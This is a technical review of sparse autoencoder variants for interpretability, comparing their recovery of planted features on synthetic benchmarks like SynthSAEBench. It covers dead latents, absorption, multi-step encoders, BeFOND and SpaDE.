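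The hierarchy is probably stronger than these settings suggest. The intended firing rates would often require a parent to have more than one active child, which the exclusion rule forbids. This would explain why the true L0 is 34 when the intended rates add up to nearly 60. A rough calculation from the stated rates gives an active parent exactly one active child more than nine times in ten. The strength of a typical feature also varies by only about a tenth of its mean, which keeps each child in a nearly fixed proportion to its parent. One merged latent can then represent a parent and child with very little error, so the problem that Matryoshka SAEs were designed to fix is common in this benchmark.

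The team trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million inputs. At its intended rate, even the rarest feature would appear about 100,000 times. They tested L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give exact scores for two of these values in the benchmark's documentation:

| Variant | F1 at L0 = 20 | F1 at L0 = 25 | MCC at 20 | MCC at 25 | Explained variance at 25 |
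|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 77.9% |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 79.2% |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.753 | 79.5% |
| L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.604 | 76.5% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.675 | 0.693 | 83.5% |

Random initialisation can't explain most of these gaps, because standard deviations across seeds were at most 0.005 for F1 and 0.003 for MCC.

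Matryoshka's lead at an L0 of 25 comes largely from how badly that setting suits the other designs. The setting seems natural for an SAE with 4,096 latents because, on average, about 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active. Matryoshka leads BatchTopK on F1 by 0.15 at an L0 of 25 but by only 0.04 at an L0 of 20, where BatchTopK is slightly ahead on MCC. If each design uses the better of the two values, Matryoshka leads JumpReLU and BatchTopK by about 0.06 on F1 and 0.04 on MCC.

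Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the better scores at an L0 of 20 to absorption. An SAE that absorbs needs fewer active latents than a correct one, so if it has to average 25, it must also activate latents whose features are absent. This fits the sweep, in which a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. It also means the right L0 depends on the SAE's design as well as the data, so even a comparison at the true L0 can favour one variant.

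JumpReLU and BatchTopK nearly tied, as one would expect from two designs that are so similar after training. Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but had the lowest F1. At an L0 of 25, about a sixth of its latents had the same best match as another latent.

No variant came close to the best possible F1. Logistic regression classifiers, trained on the true labels for the 4,096 most common features, had a mean F1 of 0.974. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a later post by one of the benchmark's authors, reports that a decoder with 4,096 latents reached an MCC of only about 0.87 even when it received the true feature activations, presumably because of hedging. By that standard, Matryoshka's MCC of 0.79 is fairly good.

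### Dead latents at low L0

Matryoshka's scores fall at the low end of the L0 sweep. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to dead latents, which became more common at an L0 of 15 in BatchTopK SAEs and especially in Matryoshka SAEs. These latents still fire, but so rarely that they contribute almost nothing. L1 SAEs avoided the problem as long as the penalty increased gradually at the start of training, and Matching Pursuit SAEs had no dead latents in any setting.

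The usual auxiliary loss trains dead latents on the error left by the full SAE. In a Matryoshka SAE, this is the wrong target for dead latents in the first group, because that group alone leaves a much larger error. The team computed a separate auxiliary loss for each group from that group's error. This reduced the number of dead latents and raised the scores, most clearly at low L0.

That result supports their explanation, but some latents still died, so dead latents may not account for the whole decline. The leading variant also received a training method designed specifically for it. The team tuned JumpReLU for this data too, by choosing its starting threshold, the width of the window in its gradient estimate and the initial size of its weights.

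### Changing one part of the generator

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then changed parts of the generator one at a time. Matryoshka stayed ahead on MCC and F1, with one main exception for MCC. Matching Pursuit continued to explain the most variance. (They also varied the overlap between features, which mainly revealed how Matching Pursuit uses overlap to improve its reconstructions.)

**Correlation strength.** The random correlations come from a set of shared influences, each of which makes some features more likely to fire and others less likely. With s for the strength setting and r for the number of influences, called the rank, the typical correlation between the Gaussian variables behind two features is

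s²√r

At the standard settings of s = 0.1 and r = 25, this is only 0.05. The correlation between the features' on/off switches is even smaller, about 0.03 for two of the most common features and 0.001 for two typical ones.

The team varied s from 0 to 0.25. Explained variance rose with s for every design except Matryoshka, an exception the team attributes to dead latents. F1 fell slightly and MCC showed no clear trend. But raising s beyond about 0.125 probably had no further effect. Above that point, the shared influences would contribute more than some feature's total variance, so the generator scales them back down. The typical Gaussian correlation would therefore never exceed about 0.08. In the small experiments, correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 between the switches themselves were enough to spoil latents. The mild effect here is therefore only weak evidence that SAEs tolerate correlation, or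 that Matryoshka would keep its lead if correlation were strong.

Changing the correlation rank from 1 to 100 at s = 0.075 had almost no effect. The paper says this is because rank changes the pattern of correlations but not their strength. But by the formula above, the typical correlation rises from about 0.006 to 0.056. Both values are too small for the change to have had much effect.

**Firing rates.** The team multiplied all firing rates by a common factor below one and reduced the SAEs' L0 in proportion, from 25 to 12.5 when the rates were halved. Matryoshka still had the best MCC and F1. This is a fairly clean test of sparsity, because a child's rate relative to its parent's stays the same and the hierarchy is just as strong. The result is good evidence that Matryoshka's lead doesn't depend on the standard benchmark's exact level of sparsity.

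**Magnitude spread.** In the standard data, most features have nearly the same strength every time they fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave all features the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10, keeping mean strengths between 4 and 5. MCC rose for all five variants, but F1 and explained variance fell at high spread. They couldn't explain why the L1 SAE then had the best MCC.

Part of the fall in F1 may come from how the paper defines a firing. The generator replaces negative strengths with zero, and at a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the strengths are negative. The paper still counts a feature with zero strength as firing, although it adds nothing to the input, so no SAE could detect these firings reliably. Zeroing also leaves fewer features contributing to an input, while the SAEs' L0 stays at 25.

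The rise in MCC may have to do with merging. When a child's strength varies widely, a merged latent fits parent and child worse than separate latents do. The L1 penalty directly rewards merging, even when the SAE can use enough latents, so L1 SAEs may gain the most when merging stops working. Nobody has tested this explanation. One could test it by raising the spread of strengths in data without a hierarchy, where L1 should lose this benefit. L1 SAEs also found directions better than TopK SAEs, as measured by matched cosine, in some of Choi and colleagues' settings.

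**Hierarchy depth.** The last change replaced the standard trees with deeper ones, with two children per parent and a depth of six. The ranking stayed much the same. With 128 roots, these trees hold 16,256 features, nearly all of those in the dataset, so the change also makes hierarchy more widespread. It tests whether Matryoshka keeps its lead when the data contain more of the structure it was built for.

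Matryoshka keeps its lead in these tests when sparsity and hierarchy depth change. But all of the tests include a hierarchy and use SAEs with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so it's unclear whether the lead depends on the hierarchy, the narrow SAE or both.

### Why the two studies rank the variants differently

The published rankings conflict less than they seem to. The five variants tested on SynthSAEBench don't include TopK. The three variants that the studies share all did so badly on the 3,200-feature data that their order there means little. Matryoshka training also could not help on that data, because independent features have no parents or children to merge.

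The direct conflict comes from a further test, in which Korznikov and colleagues trained their own four variants on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery as the average cosine between each planted feature and its nearest latent:

| Variant | Explained variance, k = 20 | Average cosine, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Average cosine, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.64 | 94.7% | 0.83 |
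| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.44 | 88.9% | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.32 | 89.1% | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.31 | 84.0% | 0.38 |

Matryoshka comes last here, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it the best on the same data. The scores are not directly comparable, partly because the measures differ. The measure in the table averages over all 16,384 planted features, including those without a latent, while the MCC on SynthSAEBench averages over the 4,096 matched pairs. Even 4,096 perfect latents would score only about 0.35 on the table's measure.

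The SAEs themselves must also have been different. Korznikov and colleagues don't state their width for this test, but the scores set a lower limit. A latent that serves m perpendicular features equally has a cosine of 1/√m with each of them. With L latents and N nearly perpendicular features, the average cosine therefore can't go much above

√(L/N)

For 4,096 latents, that is 0.5. TopK's score of 0.83 would require roughly 11,000 latents or more. The team probably used about as many latents as planted features, as in their first experiment. If so, the two studies tested SAEs of very different widths on the same data.

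More latents should make the task easier, so width alone doesn't explain why BatchTopK and Matryoshka did so badly. At k = 20, their explained variance was 79.9% and 77.3%, while SAEs with only 4,096 latents reached 78.9% and 77.0% at the same L0 in the benchmark's own runs. The average cosines show a similar pattern, since a BatchTopK SAE from the benchmark's runs would score about 0.3 on this measure. The extra latents seem to have barely helped these two designs, although TopK benefited from them.

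That pattern suggests a training failure. BatchTopK can give every input 20 latents, so a well-trained BatchTopK SAE should reconstruct at least about as well as TopK, as it did for Bussmann and colleagues on language models, but here it's ten points behind. BatchTopK's solution was worse by its own loss, which doesn't fit the explanation that looser limits let SAEs learn other good representations. The strictness of the limit doesn't seem to be what helps TopK either, since its recovery improved when k rose from 20 to 100.

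Dead latents are a plausible cause. They affected BatchTopK and Matryoshka on this data at low L0 with 4,096 latents, and an SAE with several times as many latents and the same number active would tend to have more dead ones. The same thing may have happened in the 3,200-feature experiment. Counting the latents that fire in each trained SAE would quickly test this.

The Matryoshka SAEs also had different groups. Korznikov and colleagues describe groups containing 50%, 30% and 20% of the latents in their synthetic experiments. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used nested sizes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096. The smallest size equals the number of trees, so the first group has exactly one latent for each root. The next two are fairly close to 640 and 2,688, the numbers of features in the top two and top three levels of the standard trees. Intended or not, this match may have given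 the Matryoshka SAEs an advantage that nobody could arrange on a language model. The test with deeper trees keeps the match for the first group, because those trees also have 128 roots.

Tuning can change scores by more than the gaps between designs. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes experiments on the benchmark that Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, ran largely by itself. Claude raised the F1 of a Matryoshka SAE from 0.88 to 0.97 and its MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. The F1 gain of 0.09 is larger than Matryoshka's lead of about 0.06 when each design used the better of two L0 values.

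Some changes also addressed problems seen in other experiments. Training began with a high k and lowered it gradually, which had protected SAEs from lasting errors in the 50-feature toy data. The SAE also sorted its latents by firing frequency before computing the nested losses, so a common feature no longer had to start in an early group. Other changes blocked some gradients between groups, gave more weight to badly reconstructed inputs and added a refinement step to the encoder.

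BatchTopK and JumpReLU didn't get the same attention, though at least gradually lowering k would be easy to do with BatchTopK. The post's author suspects that part of the gain comes from overfitting this one synthetic dataset, and planned to build a set of generators with different properties. Early tests on language models gave mixed results.

In the closest existing test of Matryoshka on data without a hierarchy, by Tang and colleagues, it had no consistent lead over BatchTopK. This is some evidence that Matryoshka's large lead on SynthSAEBench depends on the hierarchy, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

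A direct test would be to train all six variants, including TopK, on SynthSAEBench with and without its feature hierarchy, using both 4,096 and 16,384 latents. Removing the hierarchy would also change the firing rates, because its exclusion rule suppresses many child features, so the independent features should be set to fire at the rates measured in the standard data. The test would also require training each variant at several L0 values and counting its dead latents. The published code lets users change the hierarchy and the width separately, and a narrow SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one GPU.

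## More powerful encoders

Apart from Matching Pursuit, the variants compared so far all compute their latents in one step and differ mainly in how they choose which pre-activations to keep. A more powerful encoder could work in several steps, so that its decision about one latent depends on what the others already explain. Matching Pursuit works this way, but on SynthSAEBench it detected features worst, even though it reconstructed the data best.

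### What a one-step encoder can't compute

O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-step encoder can't find the right code for every input when there are more features than dimensions, even if a slower method could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. Amortised inference means training a network to answer in one pass instead of solving for each input separately. The theorem assumes N features in D < N dimensions and allows any combination of up to K features, where K is at least 2. The directions must also satisfy the restricted isometry property, so that each code is recoverable in principle.

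The proof assumes a perfect encoder and derives a contradiction:

1. When feature 1 fires alone with strength c₁, latent 1 must output c₁.
2. When features 1 and 2 fire together, latent 1 must still output c₁. The encoder is linear before the threshold, so latent 1's value is the sum of its responses to the two features. Its response to feature 2 must therefore be zero.
3. The same holds for every pair, so each latent responds to its own feature and no other. The N × N table of responses has non-zero entries only on its diagonal, which gives it rank N.
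4. The encoder receives only D numbers, so the table's rank can't exceed D. Since D is less than N, no such encoder exists.

Offsets don't help, and the argument also applies to JumpReLU and TopK because they pass the surviving values through unchanged. But the theorem is only about recovering exact strengths on every possible input, so a one-step encoder could still be nearly right on nearly all inputs. The theorem doesn't estimate the typical error.

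Detecting which features are present is easier than recovering their strengths, but *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for detection. Suppose features are either on or off and the data contain noise. If a feature's direction partly overlaps with another's, no function of a single weighted sum of the input gives the correct probability that the feature is present. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with its fixed threshold, but not TopK, which chooses latents using all the pre-activations.

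In their example, either rain or a sprinkler could have wet a lawn, but only rain could have wet a nearby roof. If the roof is wet, the sprinkler becomes less likely even though the lawn hasn't changed, because rain now explains the wet lawn. Statisticians call this explaining away. The correct probability of the sprinkler is 0.29 when the roof is ambiguous and 0.03 when it is wet. The best encoder that uses one weighted sum per latent gives 0.14 when the roof is ambiguous and 0.06 when it is wet.

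The gap may still be small in practice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained classifiers on SynthSAEBench's true labels, and these were nearly perfect even though each used only one weighted sum and a threshold. So a one-step encoder with the right weights would detect the common features in that data almost perfectly. The SAEs' much lower scores must come mostly from having to learn those weights without labels.

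### Better codes need the right directions

O'Neill and colleagues also measured the gap on planted data. Their main test has 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly three active per input and strengths drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compared an SAE encoder with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which put a hidden layer between the input and the latents. They also tried sparse coding, which has no encoder and adjusts each input's code by gradient steps to reduce the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. A hybrid method applies the same per-input optimisation to a trained SAE's directions. They scored the codes by the correlation between each latent's activations and its matched feature's strengths. This is the other quantity called MCC, so I'll call it code correlation.

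The results depended on what the methods had to learn:

- **Only the encoder, from the true codes.** An MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active.
- **Only the codes, with the true directions fixed.** MLPs beat the SAE encoder by nearly 10%, and the hybrid did best.
- **Both codes and directions.** The SAE, the MLPs and the hybrid ended up with similar codes. Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the rest, and its directions were also about 10% better than the SAE's.

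Sparse coding may lead partly because half of the strengths are negative, and a ReLU latent can't output negative values. Even a ReLU latent that matched its feature's positive strengths exactly and stayed at zero otherwise would have a code correlation of only about 0.73. The last test also used only 1,024 training inputs, so it is weak evidence about what SAEs learn from large datasets.

With either three or nine active features, sparse coding beat the SAE at nearly every setting of N and D. Its lead was larger where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible. MLPs scored about the same as SAEs, and slightly better as D increased.

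They then replaced the equal firing rates with a Zipf distribution, in which a few features are much more common and also stronger than the rest. These are the approximate correlations (the rows involve different methods, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful):

| What the methods know | Equal rates | Zipf |
|---|---|---|
| The true codes | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The true directions | 0.75 | 0.85 |
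| Neither | 0.7–0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |

When features fired at unequal rates, inputs were easier to encode but feature directions were harder to learn, presumably because a few strong features dominate most inputs and the rare ones appear in too few examples. Sparse coding still led when neither the codes nor the directions were given, but by a smaller margin.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separate the encoder's failures more directly from those of the directions. They test compositional generalisation, the ability to handle familiar features in combinations that never occurred in training. For example, with three features and two active per input, they train on the pairs 1–2 and 2–3 and test on 1–3. Feature 1 always comes with feature 2 in training, so a method could use feature 2 as a sign of feature 1, a shortcut that fails on the new pair.

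Their per-input method is FISTA, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the code to reduce the error and then shrinks every value towards zero. Given the true directions, it worked at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. A classifier trained on its codes predicted whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5 with about 97% accuracy on new combinations, so the problem is still solvable for those combinations.

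The team next froze the directions of trained SAEs and replaced the encoder with FISTA, starting either from zero or from the SAE's own code. Neither version recovered the features much better, because the SAEs' directions were substantially wrong. O'Neill and colleagues similarly found that per-input optimisation helped with the true directions but barely helped with an SAE's learned ones.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the directions are the bottleneck. That is right for a finished SAE, but a poor encoder may be the reason the directions are poor, because training fits the directions to the codes the encoder produces.

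Replacing the encoder throughout training helped, but only on small problems. The method alternated FISTA with updates to the directions. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 active, its code correlation reached about 0.98 with 1,000 training inputs, and the SAEs didn't reach that level even with more data. With up to 500 features, it predicted the label on new combinations with 92% accuracy, against 83% for a linear classifier on the raw inputs. But at 10,000 features its code correlation fell to about 0.3, and at 5,000 its directions had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the planted ones.

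These experiments also suggest that the unknown constant C in the compressed-sensing condition is about 2, because recovery switched from poor to good when D was about 2K ln(N/K). SynthSAEBench meets that condition, but the data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions has only half the dimensions the condition requires. TopK still recovered 99.9% of the directions in that data when all features were equally common, so an SAE can evidently learn directions from data in which many individual codes remain ambiguous.

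### Matching Pursuit step by step

Matching Pursuit SAEs use a multi-step encoder during training as well as afterwards. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the procedure, which is adapted from a signal-processing algorithm of 1993:

1. Set the residual, the part of the input still to explain, equal to the input minus an offset.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every decoder direction and choose the latent with the highest one.
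3. Add that dot product to the latent's activation and subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k steps are complete.

The algorithm has no separate encoder weights. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just used, and its length never increases. The algorithm can select a latent more than once, in which case it sums the activations.

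Consider three directions, d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 0, 1) and d₃ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and an input with feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 0.5. The dot products are:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the input | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| With the residual after step 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A TopK SAE with k = 2 that used the same directions in its encoder would activate latents 1 and 3, although feature 3 is absent. Matching Pursuit selects latent 1 and subtracts its contribution, which removes the overlap that made latent 3 look relevant, and then selects latent 2. A separately trained encoder could learn to cancel this overlap, but it can't cancel every overlap when N exceeds D.

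Using a residual doesn't by itself prevent merging, because Matching Pursuit's greedy choice can favor a merged latent. Suppose the dictionary contains separate latents for a perpendicular parent and child, plus a merged latent halfway between them. On an input with both features at strength 1, the merged latent's dot product is 1.41, compared with 1 for each separate latent. Matching Pursuit therefore picks the merged latent first, which leaves a residual of zero.

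According to Vafaii and colleagues, *From Flat to Hierarchical* nevertheless found that Matching Pursuit captures hierarchical features. In a companion study to that paper, Costa and colleagues looked for signs of hierarchy in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They compared Matching Pursuit with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. With 1,000 latents, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the images better at every k. With k fixed at 10, it kept improving as the number of latents grew, while the other designs levelled off.

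Its latents were also structured differently. Those with the highest average activations looked like whole digits, and the algorithm tended to choose them in its first steps. Later steps added pen strokes. The full set of directions overlapped more than in the other SAEs, but the latents chosen for any one image overlapped less.

This is suggestive, but a digit followed by corrections isn't the same as a parent feature with its children. MNIST has no planted features, so nobody can check whether the digits or the strokes are the right units. A procedure that always subtracts the largest component first would also tend to go from coarse to fine even if the data had no hierarchy.

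### When features overlap more

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit against known features by varying D in SynthSAEBench from 256 to 1,536. The planted directions overlap about 2.4 times as much at 256 as at 1,536. Every SAE had 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25, and the SAEs with smaller D got less training data because they have fewer weights.

More overlap lowered the explained variance of every design except Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose, but its MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting to superposition noise. The SAE uses accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error without finding the features that caused that error.

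The narrow width probably contributes to this. On an average input, about nine of the active features are outside the 4,096 most common. These nine would remain in the residual even if the SAE had a perfect latent for every common feature. Matching Pursuit uses any spare steps on latents that happen to point roughly towards that residual. Among 4,096 random directions, the best match to an arbitrary residual removes about 0.9% of its squared length at D = 1,536, but about 5% at D = 256. A one-step encoder never computes the residual, so it can't search for such matches.

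Vafaii and colleagues repeated the test of overlap as a baseline for their own method, with somewhat different data and training. These are their MCC scores, averaged over three seeds:

| Variant | D = 1,536 | D = 768 | D = 512 | D = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
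| L1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Matching Pursuit's MCC falls slightly at high overlap, while the scores of JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK fall sharply. At D = 256, Matching Pursuit has the highest MCC of the four. It does overfit, since its explained variance rises as its MCC falls, but the one-step designs lose more of the true directions. D = 256 is only about 1.2 times K ln(N/K), so the data are close to unsolvable by the compressed-sensing standard.

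The table also weakens the case for Matryoshka, which leads the one-step designs at D = 768 but does worse than JumpReLU at the other three dimensions. Tuning could be part of the reason, since Matryoshka had about 50 dead latents at D = 768 and about 250 at D = 1,536, but these are too few to explain the whole drop in MCC.

### BeFOND

The method Vafaii and colleagues propose, BeFOND, also has no encoder. Each latent i has a probability rᵢ of being on, which starts low and changes over many steps. With uᵢ for the log-odds of rᵢ, wᵢ for the latent's decoder direction and noise of variance one, the change in uᵢ at each step is proportional to

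wᵢ · (x − Σⱼ rⱼwⱼ) − ½‖wᵢ‖² − β(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰)

where the sum runs over all latents except i. The first term compares the latent's direction with the part of the input that the others don't explain. The second sets the bar, since turning the latent on reduces the squared error only if the dot product exceeds half the squared length of wᵢ. The third pulls uᵢ back towards a reference value uᵢ⁰, with strength β. Matching Pursuit never takes back a choice, whereas BeFOND can turn a latent off again when another one explains the input better.

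BeFOND also learns its directions with the natural gradient, which in effect divides each latent's update by its firing rate. Under ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often the latent fires. The intended firing rates in SynthSAEBench differ by a factor of 800, so the slowest direction would take at least 800 times as long to learn as the fastest. Adam, the optimiser most SAEs use, reduces this factor only to about its square root, 28, according to a simplified analysis in the paper. The natural gradient removes the difference, but the proof of this holds the codes fixed and assumes that the latents fire at the rates the model predicts, so it doesn't cover a full training run.

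In the test of overlap, BeFOND scored about 0.81 at D = 1,536 and 0.80 at D = 384, and still had the highest MCC at D = 256. An ablation at D = 256 supports the explanation, since MCC was 0.28 without interactions between latents and 0.69 with interactions that let overlapping latents suppress one another.

### Full width reverses the ranking

Vafaii and colleagues also gave the SAEs 16,384 latents, one for each planted feature. F1 here is the average over all planted features after one-to-one matching, so it isn't directly comparable with the F1 scores for 4,096 latents. The rows marked "modified" use improved training recipes and come from single runs, while the other rows are averages over three runs.

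| Variant | MCC | F1 | F1, rarest quarter | L0 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 45 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 35 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 20 | 5,159 |
| L1 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 35 | 149 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 30 | 2 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 45 | 504 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 35 | 495 |
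| JumpReLU, modified | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 40 | 367 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 36 | 0.3 |

With the plain recipes, the order is almost the reverse of the F1 ranking at 4,096 latents. Matching Pursuit goes from last to first among the older designs, and L1 comes second. These are also the two designs that had no trouble with dead latents in the narrower SAEs.

The modified recipes show that much of this is a training problem. The BatchTopK recipe reserves each latent's strongest activation in a batch before filling the rest of the budget. The JumpReLU and Matryoshka recipes periodically point inactive latents at the remaining reconstruction error. With these changes, all three match or beat Matching Pursuit on MCC. The recipes also changed the learning-rate schedule and the target L0, so rescuing inactive latents may not explain all of the improvement.

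Completely dead latents can't fully explain why Korznikov and colleagues found BatchTopK and Matryoshka far behind TopK on SynthSAEBench. Wide SAEs of both designs have many dead latents and improve greatly with better training. But dead latents make up only 10% of the plain BatchTopK SAE, so reviving them could add at most 0.10 to its MCC, and the modified recipe added 0.28. Latents that fire too rarely to learn their directions may account for much of the rest.

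Matching Pursuit's better result at full width also fits the explanation of its overfitting. When every feature can have its own latent, the residual contains fewer components that only an accidental match can reduce. Testing several widths at each D would show whether this is the reason.

BeFOND leads even the modified designs on all three scores. Its F1 lead over the best of them is slightly smaller on the rarest quarter of features than overall, even though its learning rule should help most with rare features. A baseline that also optimises each code separately, but learns its directions with Adam, reached an MCC of 0.78, an F1 of 0.85 overall and an F1 of 0.73 on the rarest quarter. BeFOND's lead over that baseline is largest on the rare features, which suggests that the learning rule matters as well as the better codes, though the two methods also differ in the number of inference steps.

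The benchmark may suit BeFOND unusually well, because the method treats each latent as on or off and most SynthSAEBench features each fire at nearly the same strength every time. The team also switched off the rule that makes a child's strength follow its parent's, which brings the data still closer to the on-or-off assumption. Repeating the test with widely varying strengths would show how much of BeFOND's lead depends on that assumption. BeFOND is also slow to train, taking 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK on language-model data.

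### High F1 with imperfect directions

BeFOND has an F1 of 0.97 but an MCC of only 0.90. The gap is wider for the Matryoshka SAE that Claude improved in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, which has the same F1 but an MCC of 0.84. F1 ignores direction, so a latent can fire on exactly the right inputs and still point in the wrong direction.

In the Claude experiment, the SAE had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, and a shortage of latents is enough to cause this. Take a parent whose four children have no latents of their own, and suppose exactly one child is active on 90% of the parent's inputs. Even if the parent's latent fires perfectly, the decoder can reduce the error by adding each child's average contribution. The best direction is then

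d_parent + 0.225 (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄)

if all the strengths are equal. Its cosine with the parent is 1/√(1 + 4 × 0.225²) ≈ 0.91, while the F1 is 1. This is hedging, and a better encoder can't remove it, because the codes are already correct.

BeFOND had a latent for every feature, so its gap needs another explanation. Partial absorption could be the cause. Suppose a parent's latent outputs 0.6 instead of 1 when a child is present, and the child's latent supplies the missing 0.4. The reconstruction is exact and both latents fire on the right inputs, so F1 is again 1, but the child's direction has a cosine of only 0.93 with the planted one. Rare features whose directions haven't finished converging could also lower the average. Measuring how much of the parent's direction each child's latent contains would distinguish these explanations.

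## Data in which features are not single directions

Nearly all the rankings so far come from data in which each feature is a single direction. That includes the benchmark from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, so it can't show whether Matryoshka's lead, or any other, would survive if some features were curved. Researchers use the word "nonlinear" for at least four departures from such data:

- The map from features to activations can be nonlinear. The generator then passes the feature values through something like a small neural network instead of adding up directions. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, compare data of this kind with flat data.
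- A feature can be impossible to separate with a hyperplane, so that no weighted sum with a cutoff picks out the inputs that contain it. This can happen even when features are single directions. If a weak and a strong feature share a direction, no one cutoff isolates the weak one. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, test this case.
- A feature can occupy several dimensions, either filling a flat subspace or lying on a manifold, a smooth curve or surface. Hindupur's team also varies the dimension of flat features. Three other studies plant curved ones.
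- One feature can gate another, as a parent gates its child in the toy trees and in SynthSAEBench. Each feature there still has one direction, so gating tests a different assumption.

None of the synthetic tests of the first three kinds includes BatchTopK, Matryoshka or Matching Pursuit SAEs.

### What each encoder assumes about the data

Hindupur and colleagues describe an encoder as a linear step followed by a projection, which replaces the pre-activations with the nearest point in some allowed set. For ReLU, the set contains every vector without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors must also have at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and an on/off switch, and the switch is a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones.

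The allowed set determines where in the input space a latent fires. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on every input on one side of a hyperplane. A TopK latent fires wherever its pre-activation is among the k largest, which gives wedge-shaped regions that meet at a point. ReLU and JumpReLU therefore suit features that a hyperplane can separate, while TopK suits features that differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions, because it uses k latents for every input.

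Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder, to avoid both restrictions. Each latent i has a learned point qᵢ, called a prototype, and a score

yᵢ = −a‖x − qᵢ‖²

where a is a learned scale. The encoder then outputs the vector nearest to y whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. In practice, it adds the same number to every score and sets the negative results to zero. With a = 1 and squared distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5 from three prototypes, the outputs are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. The number of active latents depends on how many prototypes are about equally close to the input, so it can vary from input to input. A penalty during training pulls the active prototypes towards the data.

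### Two tests that match SpaDE's design

The separability test uses six round clusters in two dimensions, each representing one feature. Their centres are spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, at alternating distances of 1 and 3. The three outer centres form a triangle that contains the inner clusters, so no straight line can separate an inner cluster from all three outer ones. Each SAE has 128 latents.

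The second test uses SAEs with 512 latents and data with five clusters in 128 dimensions. The clusters have equal total variance, but they spread out within flat subspaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. An SAE should use more latents on the clusters with more dimensions.

| Encoder | F1 on an outer cluster | F1 on an inner cluster | Adapts to the cluster's dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.0 | At most 0.5 | Yes |
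| JumpReLU | 1.0 | At most 0.5 | Yes |
| TopK | Mediocre | Similar | No |
| SpaDE | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |

The ceiling of 0.5 arises because a latent that points straight at an inner cluster also fires on the two outer clusters beside it, which extend further in the same direction. The latent's precision is then 1/3 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.5. A tilted latent could exclude one of the two outer clusters and score 0.67. The trained SAEs therefore fell somewhat short of the best possible straight cut, which still could not have matched SpaDE.

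TopK's result in this test is weaker evidence about its design. The six clusters are well separated by angle, as TopK requires, and an SAE with k = 1 could have divided the plane into one wedge per cluster. But the smallest k tested was 4, and the data had only two dimensions. According to Hindupur and colleagues, TopK reconstructed the data best at high L0 by using just two latents as perpendicular axes for all the data, so it could do this without learning the clusters.

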